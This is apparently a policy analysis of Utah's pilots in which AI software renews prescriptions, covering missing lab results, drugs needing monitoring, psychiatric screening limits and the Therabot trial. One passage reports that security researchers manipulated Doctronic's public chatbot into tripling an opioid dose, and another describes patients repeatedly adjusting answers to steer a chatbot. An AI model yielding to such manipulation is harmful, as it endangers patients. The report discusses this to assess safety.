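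A careful reviewer might still ask to see the hospital's result. In the first five months, Utah's physicians wanted more information before accepting about 9% of the renewals the AI recommended, so some of them do notice gaps. But a reviewer would see little reason to ask in this patient's file. If the result were on the screen, the physician could stop the renewal in seconds.

### Health records and dispensing records

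In a memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need access to patients' electronic health records. The office called a full record a "clinical narrative" and Surescripts data a "fill record". The table shows how much a reviewer could learn from each.

| Question | Full health record | Surescripts |
|---|---|---|
| Has kidney or liver function changed? | Test results and trends | No results |
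| Is the blood pressure or pulse now too low? | Measurements from visits | No measurements |
| Does the patient have a new diagnosis? | List of current problems | At most a clue from a new medicine |
| Has a doctor stopped the medicine? | Visit notes and hospital discharge summaries | The prescription may still look active |
| Has the patient reacted badly to it? | Recorded reactions, even to a single dose | At most a clue from a supply never collected |
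| Does the patient collect it on time? | Sometimes a clinician's note | Dates and quantities |

A full record can have gaps too. By 2021, about 96% of American general hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors used certified record systems, but those systems often fail to exchange information. If Doctronic obtained the man's record from his family clinic before the clinic had filed the hospital's letter, the record would still show an eGFR of 58. But it would also show that the result was old, which would give the reviewer a reason to look for a newer one.

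Doctronic tells patients that it reviews each request against their "full medication history". Even a perfect medication history contains no kidney test.

### The state's comparison with ordinary renewals

The office argued that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. It cited clinicians who cover a colleague's queue and pharmacists who dispense emergency supplies, which only Arizona and Oklahoma limit to declared emergencies. It also cited telehealth companies, which have for years renewed medicines for patients their clinicians don't know, usually without earlier records. The office concluded that requiring full records would hold Doctronic to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

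These examples support the state's position to different degrees. A pharmacist's emergency supply is a stopgap for a patient whose prescriber can't be reached, while Doctronic offers renewal as a regular service. A covering clinician usually works for the clinic that holds the patient's chart, and can open it if a request looks odd. Telehealth is the closest match, because the clinician there may know as little as Doctronic's reviewer. But the memorandum shows only that telehealth companies renew medicines this way, and gives no figures on how often their patients are harmed.

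The office conceded that the comparison "is not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". Doctronic's pilot mainly covers chronic disease, and the office acknowledged that missing information matters most there, because the right dose can depend on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit.

### Encouragement instead of a requirement

The office considered three options:

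- **Option A, a requirement:** Doctronic could renew a medicine only if it retrieved the patient's record through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit to the platform. After the appointment, Doctronic would keep its own record for the patient.
- **Option B, encouragement:** Doctronic would recommend sharing the record or booking the free appointment. Patients could decline both and still get a renewal, but the company would have to ask why and record the reason.
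- **Option C, no change.**

It chose Option B for three reasons. It thought a requirement would add little safety, because the formulary already left out the riskiest medicines and physicians were checking every renewal in phase one. It considered the remaining information gap comparable to that in ordinary renewals. It also wanted to keep collecting data on the pilot and to learn why patients do not share their records.

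A requirement would also have restricted access. Estimates of the share of American adults without a primary care provider range from about 10% to 25%, and the figure for Utah is 22%. The office worried that Option A would shut out many of the people who could benefit most.

Under Option A, a patient with no doctor could still qualify by accepting the free appointment, so the 22% is not an estimate of how many people the option would exclude. Only people who could not or would not use either route would lose access, and their number is unknown.

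Option A is weak in a different way, because a telehealth appointment would satisfy it even if nobody obtained a test result. The man on metformin could give the telehealth doctor the same truthful answers, and Doctronic would then have a health record for him with no kidney test in it.

The office's first reason also depends on phase one, when a physician checks each renewal. But the physician doesn't have the missing record either, so the review does little to make up for its absence.

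A narrower rule would protect the man better than any of the three options. Utah could require a recent test result for each medicine that needs one, and accept it from any reliable source. Many patients can open their lab reports on their phones, and Doctronic's software already reads photographs of labels. Patients whose medicine needs no test, such as an allergy spray, would not have to provide anything.

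Utah appears to have adopted something like Option B. Its slides for the medical board list "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the pilot, but give no details. The office's published list of contract changes does not mention health records.

### Medicines that need monitoring

Much of the case for Option B rests on the claim that the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the signed list includes levothyroxine, spironolactone and apixaban, which all normally require periodic blood tests. It also includes hydroxychloroquine, which requires eye examinations. The list does exclude some drugs that need especially close monitoring, such as warfarin, lithium, methotrexate and digoxin.

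Levothyroxine replaces missing thyroid hormone. Its US prescribing information recommends a thyroid test 6 to 8 weeks after a dose change, then every 6 to 12 months once the dose is stable. Too much levothyroxine can cause an irregular heartbeat and weaken bones. A patient may mistake the early symptoms for signs of stress or age and never mention them to the software.

Spironolactone treats heart failure and high blood pressure, but it can raise potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. The prescribing information recommends a potassium test within a week of starting the drug or changing the dose, and regular tests after that. The danger is greater for patients with poor kidney function and for those who also take a medicine such as lisinopril. A reviewer can learn from Surescripts that a patient takes both drugs, but not what her potassium level is.

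Patients taking apixaban don't need the frequent clotting tests that warfarin requires, but guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology recommend checking their kidney and liver function at least once a year. According to the prescribing information, most patients with atrial fibrillation need half the usual dose if they meet two of three conditions: they are at least 80, weigh 60 kg or less, or have a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL (creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove). A 79-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.6 mg/dL meets one condition. When she turns 80, she meets a second, and her old dose becomes too high even though her health hasn't changed. Doctronic can work out her age but may not have her creatinine level.

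Hydroxychloroquine can permanently damage the retina, and early damage often causes no symptoms. The American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends an eye exam within the first year and annual screening after five years, or sooner for people at higher risk, including those with kidney disease. The formulary's exclusion covers only laboratory monitoring, and the signed workflow tells the software to ask about laboratory tests, so a patient could renew for years without anyone asking about her eyes.

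None of these medicines needs a test before every renewal. A patient on a stable dose of levothyroxine with a normal test result in January could reasonably renew in April and July. Someone only has to know the date and result of the last test.

The memorandum contradicts itself on this point. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy first lists useful tests that a full record may contain, including kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, and thyroid tests. Doctronic's formulary includes medicines of all these kinds. The office then claims that the formulary excludes the medicines for which a full record "would matter most", yet it proposes blood tests for several that remain. In its answers to the public, the office now makes the narrower claim that the pilots exclude higher-risk categories "needing continuous monitoring". That is easier to defend,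 but it doesn't show that reviewers can manage without test results.

### Proposed conditions for riskier medicines

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had publicly questioned several medicines on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed the following changes in the same memorandum. The last column gives what the office's later answers to the public show about each.

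| Medicine | Proposal in May 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it, along with any similar drugs for heart rhythm | Removed |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | First supply of 30 days; safety questions before every renewal; current laboratory results on file; physician visit at about day 90, then twice a year | Not mentioned |
| Corticosteroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | No autonomous renewal of short, tapering courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter | Not mentioned |
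| Chlorthalidone | Blood test for salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first renewal; physician visit at day 90 | Not mentioned |

The safety questions for the three blood thinners would also cover aspirin and anti-inflammatory painkillers that the patient has recently started. These drugs raise the risk of bleeding and may not appear in Surescripts, because people often buy them without a prescription. At the visits for long-term prednisone, the physician would assess the patient's blood sugar, bone density and risk of adrenal suppression, in which the body stops making enough of its own steroid hormones.

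Doctronic's undated public list of 190 medicines still includes flecainide, which the state has removed. Of the original 192 entries, it omits only the butalbital headache medicine, which the state has also removed, and lidocaine patches.

It is unclear whether the other conditions are in force. They do not appear in the list of contract changes, but the agreement lets the office's director amend Doctronic's protocol in writing, so the company may already follow them. The state could clear this up by publishing the current protocol for each medicine.

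The proposals would leave gaps even if they all took effect. The office proposed conditions for clopidogrel but not for ticagrelor, which also prevents clots and is on the formulary. It proposed a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for hydrochlorothiazide, a related diuretic that can also lower sodium and potassium. The memorandum contains no specific conditions for metformin, spironolactone, levothyroxine or hydroxychloroquine.

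### The pharmacist's check

A pharmacist is the last professional who can stop a renewal before the patient gets the medicine, and sometimes knows things that Doctronic's physician does not. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, points out that pharmacists know what other medicines a patient receives and can measure vital signs. For example, a pharmacist could take the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, which the software cannot do. A pharmacist who has served a patient for years may also notice that the patient has become confused or lost weight.

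This check is weaker if she uses several pharmacies or if a relative collects the medicine. A local pharmacist also often lacks laboratory results and visit notes. In the metformin example, the pharmacist would see a familiar medicine at the usual dose, collected on time. The label would show that an AI produced the renewal, but not how well the man's kidneys were working.

The pilots also do not require pharmacists to do an extra clinical review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it designs the pilots "to change as little as possible about how a pharmacist works". This avoids adding to pharmacists' workload, and some pharmacists told the office that the service was convenient when a patient needed a new authorisation. But it means the state can't count on pharmacists to measure blood pressure or ask for test results.

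A pharmacist with doubts can contact a Doctronic physician, who may have no more of the patient's history than the software had. The patient's usual doctor is more likely to have the missing result. Doctronic normally has that doctor's details from the label and can give them to the pharmacist on request.

Nau also warned that the usual doctor would not learn of the renewal without looking for it. This removes a safeguard in many ordinary renewals. If the man's pharmacy had asked his own clinic to renew the metformin, someone there might have opened his chart and found the hospital's letter. Doctronic could restore some of this protection by notifying the original prescriber of each request, who could object but would not have to approve it. This would not help patients who no longer have a doctor, and a busy clinic might ignore the notices.

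### Ideal care, ordinary care or no renewal

The information gap looks more or less serious depending on what the AI is compared with. The Utah Medical Licensing Board compares it with near-ideal care, in which a clinician reassesses the patient before every renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that the pilot's safeguards were "designed to replicate the standard of care", and that the AI's assessment mirrors how clinicians make decisions. Supporters who emphasise missed medicine compare it with no renewal at all.

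Ideal care is a useful goal, but requiring it before allowing the service would be too strict, because many human renewals would fall short of it. Comparing the service with no renewal at all is too lenient for most patients. Nau expects that many patients will learn at the pharmacy that their prescription has run out, and that the pharmacy will then contact their usual doctor, as it does now. For those patients, the alternative to Doctronic is an ordinary renewal, perhaps after a delay.

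Patients with a regular doctor should therefore get renewals at least as safe as those from that doctor's clinic, counting any protection the clinic gains from having their chart. For patients without a regular doctor, the fair comparison is with what they would do otherwise. They might use another telehealth service, visit urgent care or stop taking the medicine.

The same AI could be worse than the alternative for patients who have a regular doctor and better for those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people request a renewal and 220 of them have no regular doctor, in line with the state's figure for Utah adults. Suppose also that the AI makes ten unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests, while an ordinary clinic with the patient's chart makes five. For the 780 people with a doctor, the AI adds about four unsafe approvals, although it also helps anyone whose clinic would have been too slow. For the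 other 220, it makes about two unsafe approvals, but if one in five would otherwise have run out of medication, it also prevents 44 interruptions in treatment.

A reviewer who lacks information could approve a short supply instead of choosing between a full renewal and a refusal. For example, a patient on apixaban could have a stroke if she runs out, or bleed if her dose is too high. If she has no recent kidney test, a physician could approve a short supply while she gets one. The state's comparison with pharmacists' emergency supplies supports this much better than a series of 90-day renewals.

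### Data that would settle the question

The state could start by having Doctronic report, for each renewal of a medicine that needs monitoring, whether the reviewing physician saw the relevant test result and how old it was. The problem would be small if 95% of metformin renewals had a kidney test result from the past year. If only 30% did, approval of the other 70% would be little evidence that the drug was still safe for those patients.

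A second study could measure how often seeing a full health record changes the decision. With patients' consent, a physician would first decide on each request using only Doctronic's file, then decide again after seeing the patient's record from a health system that has joined the state's programme. If the physician reversed 15 of 500 approvals, the true reversal rate would probably be between 2% and 5%. Researchers should report the results by medicine, because the rate for spironolactone could be high even if the average is low.

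They should also review a sample of ordinary clinic renewals in the same way. This would show how often covering clinicians miss something in a chart they could have opened. The state's argument depends on that figure, which the memorandum does not include.

Doctronic should ask each patient whether they have a regular doctor and what they would do if the service were unavailable. Pharmacy records could later show how many patients went without their medicine after the software refused their requests, and for how long.

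## Whether review can make psychiatric medication renewal safe

If a metformin request lacks a kidney test, someone can usually obtain one, but depression has no equivalent test. A clinician judges whether a patient on sertraline is still well mainly from what she says and how she seems as she says it, and a doctor who reads an AI's text interview sees only her words. Review can catch a wrong dose or a warning that the software failed to act on, but it can do little about a reassuring answer that is wrong.

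### What a psychiatrist observes

In an ordinary appointment, a psychiatrist notices whether the patient speaks unusually fast or slowly, looks after himself, avoids a subject or seems different from last time. In Hart's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs*, Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, says he pays attention to what patients leave out and how they present themselves. A typed answer such as "I'm fine" can look the same on a screen whether the patient wrote it at once or after a long hesitation.

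Blood tests mostly help rule out other causes of a patient's symptoms, such as thyroid disease. Questionnaires turn symptoms into a score, but the score depends on what the patient reports.

Measurements still matter for some psychiatric medicines. The US prescribing information for citalopram sets a maximum of 20 mg a day for patients over 60, because higher doses can disturb the heart's rhythm. Software can check age and dose every time, perhaps more reliably than a busy doctor. Venlafaxine can raise blood pressure, which a text interview cannot measure. According to TechRepublic, Legion's agreement excludes medicines that need new laboratory work or an electrocardiogram for safe renewal, but it permits venlafaxine.

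### Legion's eligibility rules and hard stops

Legion's agreement is much stricter than Doctronic's about which patients may use the service. Besides the rule on hospital stays, it excludes anyone whose dose or medicine recently changed. Patients must also check in with a health care provider after ten renewals or six months, whichever comes first. With 30-day supplies, ten renewals last about ten months, so the six-month limit would normally come first.

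TechRepublic lists 13 medicines in the formulary, Hart counts 15, and *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform* (Pennic, 2026) lists five. The company may plan to start with fewer medicines than the agreement allows.

Hart reports that the software asks about symptoms, side effects, whether the medicine works, suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. The table shows how each rule would probably work and where it could fail.

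| Rule | Likely means of detection | How the software could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidality | Questions about suicidal thoughts and self-harm | The patient hides the thoughts, or they begin after the interview |
| Mania | Questions about symptoms; unusual replies | The patient feels well and sees no problem |
| Pregnancy | A direct question | She does not know yet, or becomes pregnant during the supply |
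| Severe adverse effects | Questions about side effects and severe reactions | The patient blames age, stress or another illness |
| Psychiatric hospital stay in the past year | The patient's answer, or a record if Legion obtains one | The patient does not mention it and no record reaches Legion |
| Recent change of dose or medicine | Prescription label and the patient's answer | The label is old, or a doctor changed the dose by phone |

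Mania is a particular concern because an antidepressant can trigger it in someone with bipolar disorder. Its milder form, hypomania, can feel good, with more energy and less need for sleep. A patient asked about the medicine may therefore say it is working better than ever, even though these changes may be a reason to stop it.

Doctors often miss bipolar disorder too. *Perceptions and impact of bipolar disorder* (Hirschfeld, Lewis and Vornik, 2003) surveyed members of a patient support organisation who had the condition. Of these, 69% reported an earlier misdiagnosis, most often depression. The software should therefore ask about sleep, spending and unusual energy, since few patients would volunteer that they are manic.

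A patient who reports a pregnancy needs a quick decision about her medication more than a refusal to renew it. Some antidepressants carry risks for the fetus, but stopping treatment can also harm the mother. In *Relapse of Major Depression During Pregnancy in Women Who Maintain or Discontinue Antidepressant Treatment*, Cohen, Altshuler and colleagues (2006) followed pregnant women with a history of depression and found that 68% of those who stopped their medicine relapsed, compared with 26% of those who continued. The women chose whether to stop, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, a patient who reports a pregnancy and then goes a week without tablets while waiting for a decision may be worse off than if she had not reported it.

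Severe adverse effects can be hard for patients to recognise. SSRIs sometimes lower blood sodium, especially in older people, which can cause confusion, and a confused patient may not realise that she is confused. A relative or pharmacist may notice first, which is a good reason to let pharmacists escalate cases, as Legion's agreement does.

The hospital rule excludes people in the months after discharge, when the risk of suicide is highest. It is easier to verify because a hospital stay leaves a record. Legion could check the answer with the patient's psychiatrist or a health information exchange instead of relying on the patient. A reviewer with that record can correct a wrong answer in seconds.

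### What happens after a hard stop

Detecting danger helps only if someone responds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells patients that a risk such as suicidality triggers immediate review by a licensed clinician. But according to TechRepublic's account of the agreement, urgent reviews need only reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours".

That phrase is ambiguous. If it means 24 hours on working days, a patient who reports suicidal thoughts on Friday evening should be in the queue by the end of Monday. If it counts only eight hours per working day, the deadline could be the end of Wednesday. Neither is fast enough for someone in immediate danger. Legion may respond much faster in practice, but Utah should set a deadline in clock hours in the agreement and require the software to offer a crisis line immediately.

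Stopping the renewal also delays the medicine. A clinician could authorise a few days' supply while assessing the patient, unless the medicine itself is the danger. Without that supply, a depressed patient who answers honestly could end up both unwell and in withdrawal.

### Antidepressants on Doctronic's formulary

Eleven of the 13 medicines that TechRepublic names for Legion are also on Doctronic's signed list. Doctronic's list includes nortriptyline and doxepin, which are from an older family called tricyclics. Tricyclics are generally more dangerous in overdose than SSRIs, so doctors often limit how much a patient at risk keeps at home. Doctronic may supply up to 90 days' worth.

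The protocol in Doctronic's agreement lists no psychiatric hard stops. It does not mention suicidality or mania, and it does not exclude patients who recently left a psychiatric hospital. Besides general triggers for escalation, it calls for alerts for "clinical deterioration indicators" and questions about symptoms of the underlying condition. For a patient on sertraline, those questions could cover suicidal thoughts, but the protocol does not require them to.

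In its answers to the public, the office says that signs of a worsening condition trigger escalation in all the prescribing pilots, and that the pilots have not included unstable patients. Doctronic may therefore already use stricter questions than it agreed to.

As published, though, the two agreements leave a gap. Legion must refuse to renew sertraline for a man who left a psychiatric hospital five months ago. He could then ask Doctronic, whose agreement has no such rule, and neither agreement is known to require the companies to share refusals. Utah could close the gap by applying Legion's hard stops to every company's antidepressant renewals.

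### What a "no" about suicidal thoughts can show

McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined about 70 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The odds of suicide were about 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed such thoughts as among those who had not. But the studies had recorded suicidal thoughts in only 41% of the people who died by suicide.

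The results depended on the setting. Among current and former psychiatric patients, 46% of those who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 19% of those who did not. In primary care and other non-psychiatric settings, the figures were 22% and 4%. The studies varied widely, so these averages are only a rough guide to any one service.

Suppose 100,000 patients request a renewal and 100 of them will later die by suicide, a rate invented for this example. If their answers matched what the studies recorded, the screening question would sort them as follows.

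| | Psychiatric settings | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Later die by suicide and answer "yes" | 46 | 22 |
| Later die by suicide and answer "no" | 54 | 78 |
| Do not die by suicide but answer "yes" | About 19,000 | About 4,000 |

With the psychiatric figures, 54 of the 100 pass the question by answering "no", and they are among about 81,000 people who gave that answer. A reviewing doctor can pick them out only if something else in their files differs, such as worse sleep or a long gap between prescription collections. Otherwise the doctor is choosing at random, and phoning 1,000 of those 81,000 people would reach, on average, fewer than one of the 54.

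As with the metformin patient, neither closer reading nor a blinded review would help if the file contained no other clue. Legion could therefore meet its 98% and 99% thresholds without anyone learning how many patients in danger the screening had missed.

Some of the 54 would have answered truthfully, because suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours. The studies cannot separate people who concealed such thoughts from people whose thoughts began later, and even a perfect detector of false answers would miss the second group. Missing these thoughts also differs from overlooking a kidney test, because a patient at risk of suicide needs to talk with a clinician, and refusing them sertraline would often be the wrong response.

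Asking patients about thoughts of death or self-harm is still worthwhile because it identifies a group that needs help, even though it can't rule out risk in everyone else. Simon, Rutter and colleagues (2013), in *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?*, studied more than 84,000 American outpatients who had filled in a common depression questionnaire. Among those who reported such thoughts nearly every day, 4% attempted suicide within a year, compared with 0.4% of those who reported none.

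### Whether human clinicians do better

Human clinicians share much of this limit. Kious stressed that much of psychiatry relies on what patients report, whoever asks the questions. Fuller assessments help only a little. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) examined methods that combined several risk factors and found that the high-risk groups contained 56% of the patients who later died by suicide. In the example above, such methods would miss 44 of the 100 people instead of 54.

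People may even be more open with software than with a person. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people speak to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. But none of them was trying to get a prescription, and a patient who knows that a truthful answer could delay a renewal has a reason not to give it.

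Kious worries that patients could keep adjusting their answers to a chatbot until they get the result they want. Patients can mislead a doctor too, but few would restart an appointment several times to change their answers. Legion could save every answer, including those from abandoned attempts, and send any request with a changed safety answer to a clinician, who would see the earlier answers as well as the final transcript.

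Hart reports that security researchers manipulated Doctronic's software into tripling a patient's opioid dose. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that they used the company's public chatbot, and that the Utah service has some separate safeguards. Since neither pilot may renew opioids, the demonstration is better evidence of how easily users can steer a chatbot than of what Utah's patients could obtain.

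### The harm of interrupted treatment

A patient who runs out of an antidepressant can develop dizziness, nausea, anxiety or sensations like electric shocks. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) found that 31% of people had at least one such symptom after stopping an antidepressant, compared with 17% after stopping a placebo. About 3% had severe symptoms. Missing a few days of venlafaxine or paroxetine can cause symptoms because these drugs leave the body quickly, while fluoxetine takes weeks to clear.

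Stopping can also bring the depression back. The best-known trial of this is ANTLER, which Lewis, Marston and colleagues (2021) reported in *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care*. They recruited 478 patients from 150 British general practices. All the patients felt well enough to consider stopping, and all had either had at least two episodes of depression or taken antidepressants for two years or more. They were taking citalopram, fluoxetine, sertraline or mirtazapine, all of which are on Legion's list, according to TechRepublic.

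Half of the patients continued their medicine. The other half spent up to two months reducing it, then took a placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers who assessed them knew who was in which group. Within a year, 39% of those who continued had relapsed, compared with 56% of those who stopped, so stopping led to about 17 more relapses per 100 patients.

ANTLER is strong evidence that antidepressants keep protecting many long-term users from relapse, but it did not test late renewals. Someone who runs out of medication on a Friday stops abruptly, which could make withdrawal worse than it was in the trial. They probably restart within days, though, so relapse should be less likely than after a year on placebo. Supporters of the pilot therefore cannot use the 17 extra relapses to estimate how many relapses faster renewal would prevent.

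The 39% relapse rate among patients who kept taking their tablets is just as important for judging the software, because these patients felt well at the start. If the risk of relapse were constant, about 12% of patients who were still well would relapse during each 90-day supply, or 4% during each 30-day supply, so being stable at one renewal is only moderate evidence of being stable at the next.

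This gives Utah a rough check on Legion. Pennic lists loss of efficacy among the reasons for escalation. If Legion's patients resemble those in ANTLER and renew every 90 days, about 30 of the first 250 requests should come from people who have relapsed since their last supply. The number could be lower, because some would already have called a doctor and Legion's patients may be healthier. But if the software escalated only two or three requests for worsening symptoms, the most likely explanation would be that it was missing relapses, even if the reviewers often agreed with it.

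### Treatment that nobody reassesses

The opposite harm occurs when renewal is so easy that nobody asks whether the patient still needs the medicine. Kious told Hart that automation could add to an "epidemic of over-treatment" in psychiatry. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, said some patients benefit from staying on their medicine, while others would do better to reduce or stop it.

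ANTLER supports both halves of that statement. Stopping raised the risk of relapse, but 44% of the patients who stopped did not relapse within a year. Long-term use can cause sexual problems, weight gain or emotional flatness, so a patient who could stop without relapsing may be putting up with side effects for protection she no longer needs. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which patients will relapse. A doctor and patient have to discuss stopping, reduce the dose slowly and watch what happens. Legion's software cannot do this because it is not allowed to change a dose.

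Many people never have that conversation. *Antidepressant Use Among Persons Aged 12 and Over* (Pratt, Brody and Gu, 2017) reports that a quarter of Americans who took antidepressants had done so for ten years or more. Some of them need lifelong treatment, but renewal by human clinicians has not prevented very long use.

Inviting patients to review their medicine can lead some of them to stop taking it. *Internet and Telephone Support for Discontinuing Long-Term Antidepressants* (Kendrick, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) describes a British trial of 330 long-term users who were no longer depressed and were willing to try stopping. Family doctors reviewed patients in both groups, and one group also received online and telephone support. After six months, more than 40% of each group had stopped. Volunteers for such a trial are unusually keen to stop, so the share would be lower among all patients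 who renew.

Legion's six-month check-in rule could be better than ordinary care for a patient whose clinic has renewed the same tablets for years. Under Doctronic's unspecified limit on renewals, the same patient might go much longer without a check-in. But if Legion's clinician asks only whether there are any problems, renewals can continue for another six months without a reassessment of the treatment. Utah could require the clinician to record the reason for continuing and the date of the last discussion about stopping.

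A reviewer in the renewal queue is badly placed to do this work. For each request, the reviewer decides whether another 90 days is acceptable, and for a stable patient the answer is nearly always yes. Twenty correct approvals in a row can keep a patient on treatment for about five years without anyone having decided that it should last that long.

### The psychiatrists' objections and Legion's reply

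The psychiatrists Hart interviewed also doubted that the pilot addresses the shortage of care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. Kious expects the service not to reach those who need care most, because a patient must already have a prescription and a treatment plan. He said most psychiatrists would probably renew an established patient's prescription without an appointment or a fee, unless they were worried about the patient or the medicine. Legion's software must hand over most of the cases that would worry them.

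Kious has a good point about direct access, since a person who cannot find a psychiatrist has no prescription for the software to renew. The pilot could still help indirectly by freeing clinicians' time. If each renewal takes a clinician two minutes, automating 1,000 of them would free about 30 hours, even if clinicians still reviewed a 5–10% sample. That is enough for about 30 hour-long first appointments, though escalations would use up some of the time, and the clinic would have to give the rest to new patients to improve access.

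Legion also has a financial incentive to keep patients on medication. Hart reported that it charges a subscription of $19 a month, which patients no longer need once they stop needing the medicine. The office says its agreements ensure that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but that doesn't remove this incentive. Charging a fee for each assessment, whatever the outcome, would weaken it.

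Arthur MacWaters, Legion's co-founder, replied that any remote care carries risks, with or without AI. He said the workflow "does not rely on a single self-reported answer", and pointed to the limits on medicines and patients, the safety screens, the pharmacists and the option to escalate. He also called the pilot critical for people in areas with too few mental health professionals.

The limits on medicines are the most convincing part of his reply, because they work even if the patient says nothing useful. Excluding lithium, antipsychotics and tricyclics reduces the harm from a missed warning. Asking more questions adds less protection than it might seem to, because a patient who wants to hide a relapse can give ten consistent answers as easily as one. The doctor who reviews those answers has no other source of information unless Legion supplies one.

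Neither psychiatrist rejected the idea outright. Kious said it could be safe in principle but everything depends on the details, and he wanted more transparency and testing first. Torous said he would avoid it for now. The company has been less cautious. Its refill site advertised nationwide service in 2026, and its Y Combinator profile describes the goal as "autonomous mental healthcare". *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company planned to launch the pilot by the end of the year. The pilot had still not begun by December.

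### Follow-up that would settle the dispute

The delay gives Utah a chance to decide what to measure before the first patient enrols. Legion must report acceptances, refusals, agreement rates, complaints and adverse outcomes each month. Those figures would not show whether patients who relapse unnoticed are passing the screening. To find that out, someone has to contact patients after the renewal decision, including those the software refused.

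The next table gives the estimated number of patients per group that a one-year randomised trial of AI renewal against patients' usual clinics would need for an 80% chance of detecting the increase shown. The relapse rate comes from ANTLER. The rate of suicide attempts comes from the outpatients in Simon's study who reported no suicidal thoughts, whose suicide rate was 0.03%. The rate of emergency visits is an assumption.

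| Outcome within a year | Usual clinic | Increase to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse of depression | 39% | To 49% | About 380 |
| Psychiatric emergency visit | 3% | To 6% | About 750 |
| Suicide attempt | 0.4% | To 0.8% | About 5,800 |
| Death by suicide | 0.03% | To 0.06% | About 78,000 |

Legion's first two phases cover 1,250 requests. If each patient renewed four times a year, those requests would come from only about 310 people, too few to detect a trend in relapses, let alone suicides. Utah should still investigate every death and every hospital visit for self-harm, because a single case can reveal a broken hard stop.

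Relapse is the most practical main outcome. Researchers could interview patients by phone every three months, without knowing who had renewed through the AI, and compare their findings with what the same patients told the software. If 40 patients had relapsed and the software had escalated 30 of them, Utah would have its first detection rate for the software, 75%. The reviewers' rate would be the share of the other ten that they caught, which would probably be low unless they had more than the transcript.

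The trial should also count days without medicine, because a service that misses a few relapses but prevents many interruptions might still leave patients better off. Time since the last clinician contact would be the easiest measure to collect, because the software could record it at every renewal. If the typical gap grew from five months to eleven in the AI group but stayed the same in the other group, that would support Kious's worry about unexamined treatment well before anyone could measure the harm.

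## AI therapy under clinician supervision

When an AI handles a request to renew sertraline, the supervising clinician can check a single decision to approve, refuse or escalate it, but therapy has no such decision. A patient may exchange hundreds of messages with a therapy chatbot over several weeks, and any reply could do harm. Harm can also build up across replies that each look fine. If a chatbot sympathises every evening with a depressed woman's wish to avoid her friends, she may become more isolated even though a reviewer would not have stopped any of the messages.

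### Ways to supervise a conversation

A clinician can read each reply before the chatbot sends it. As with reviewing a prescription before it is issued, only this arrangement can keep a bad reply from reaching the patient. But the patient then has to wait for every answer, and much of a chatbot's appeal is that it replies at once.

In live monitoring, staff follow conversations as they happen and step in when something goes wrong. The patient may already have read a bad reply from the AI by then, but staff can correct it while she is still online.

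Supervision through risk alerts requires far fewer people. Software scans the messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, and escalates the conversations it flags to a clinician. The clinician never sees a conversation that the software wrongly classifies as safe.

In periodic review, a clinician looks at each patient's progress every week or month. That is too slow for an emergency, but it is the best way to notice that the therapy isn't helping or that the patient relies too much on the chatbot.

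### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence comes from Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the Therabot study the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot.

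The researchers recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, Therabot prompted its users to talk every day. For the next four weeks, they could still use it but received no prompts.

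Therabot users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. People on the waiting list, who had no access to the chatbot, also improved. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that after eight weeks, scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with a range of 0 to 27, had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. The waiting-list group's improvement on this measure was more than half as large as the Therabot group's.

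The 3.7-point difference is still a worthwhile average benefit. After eight weeks, the groups differed by 0.79 standard deviations on anxiety, which researchers usually consider large or nearly so, and by 0.63 on weight concerns.

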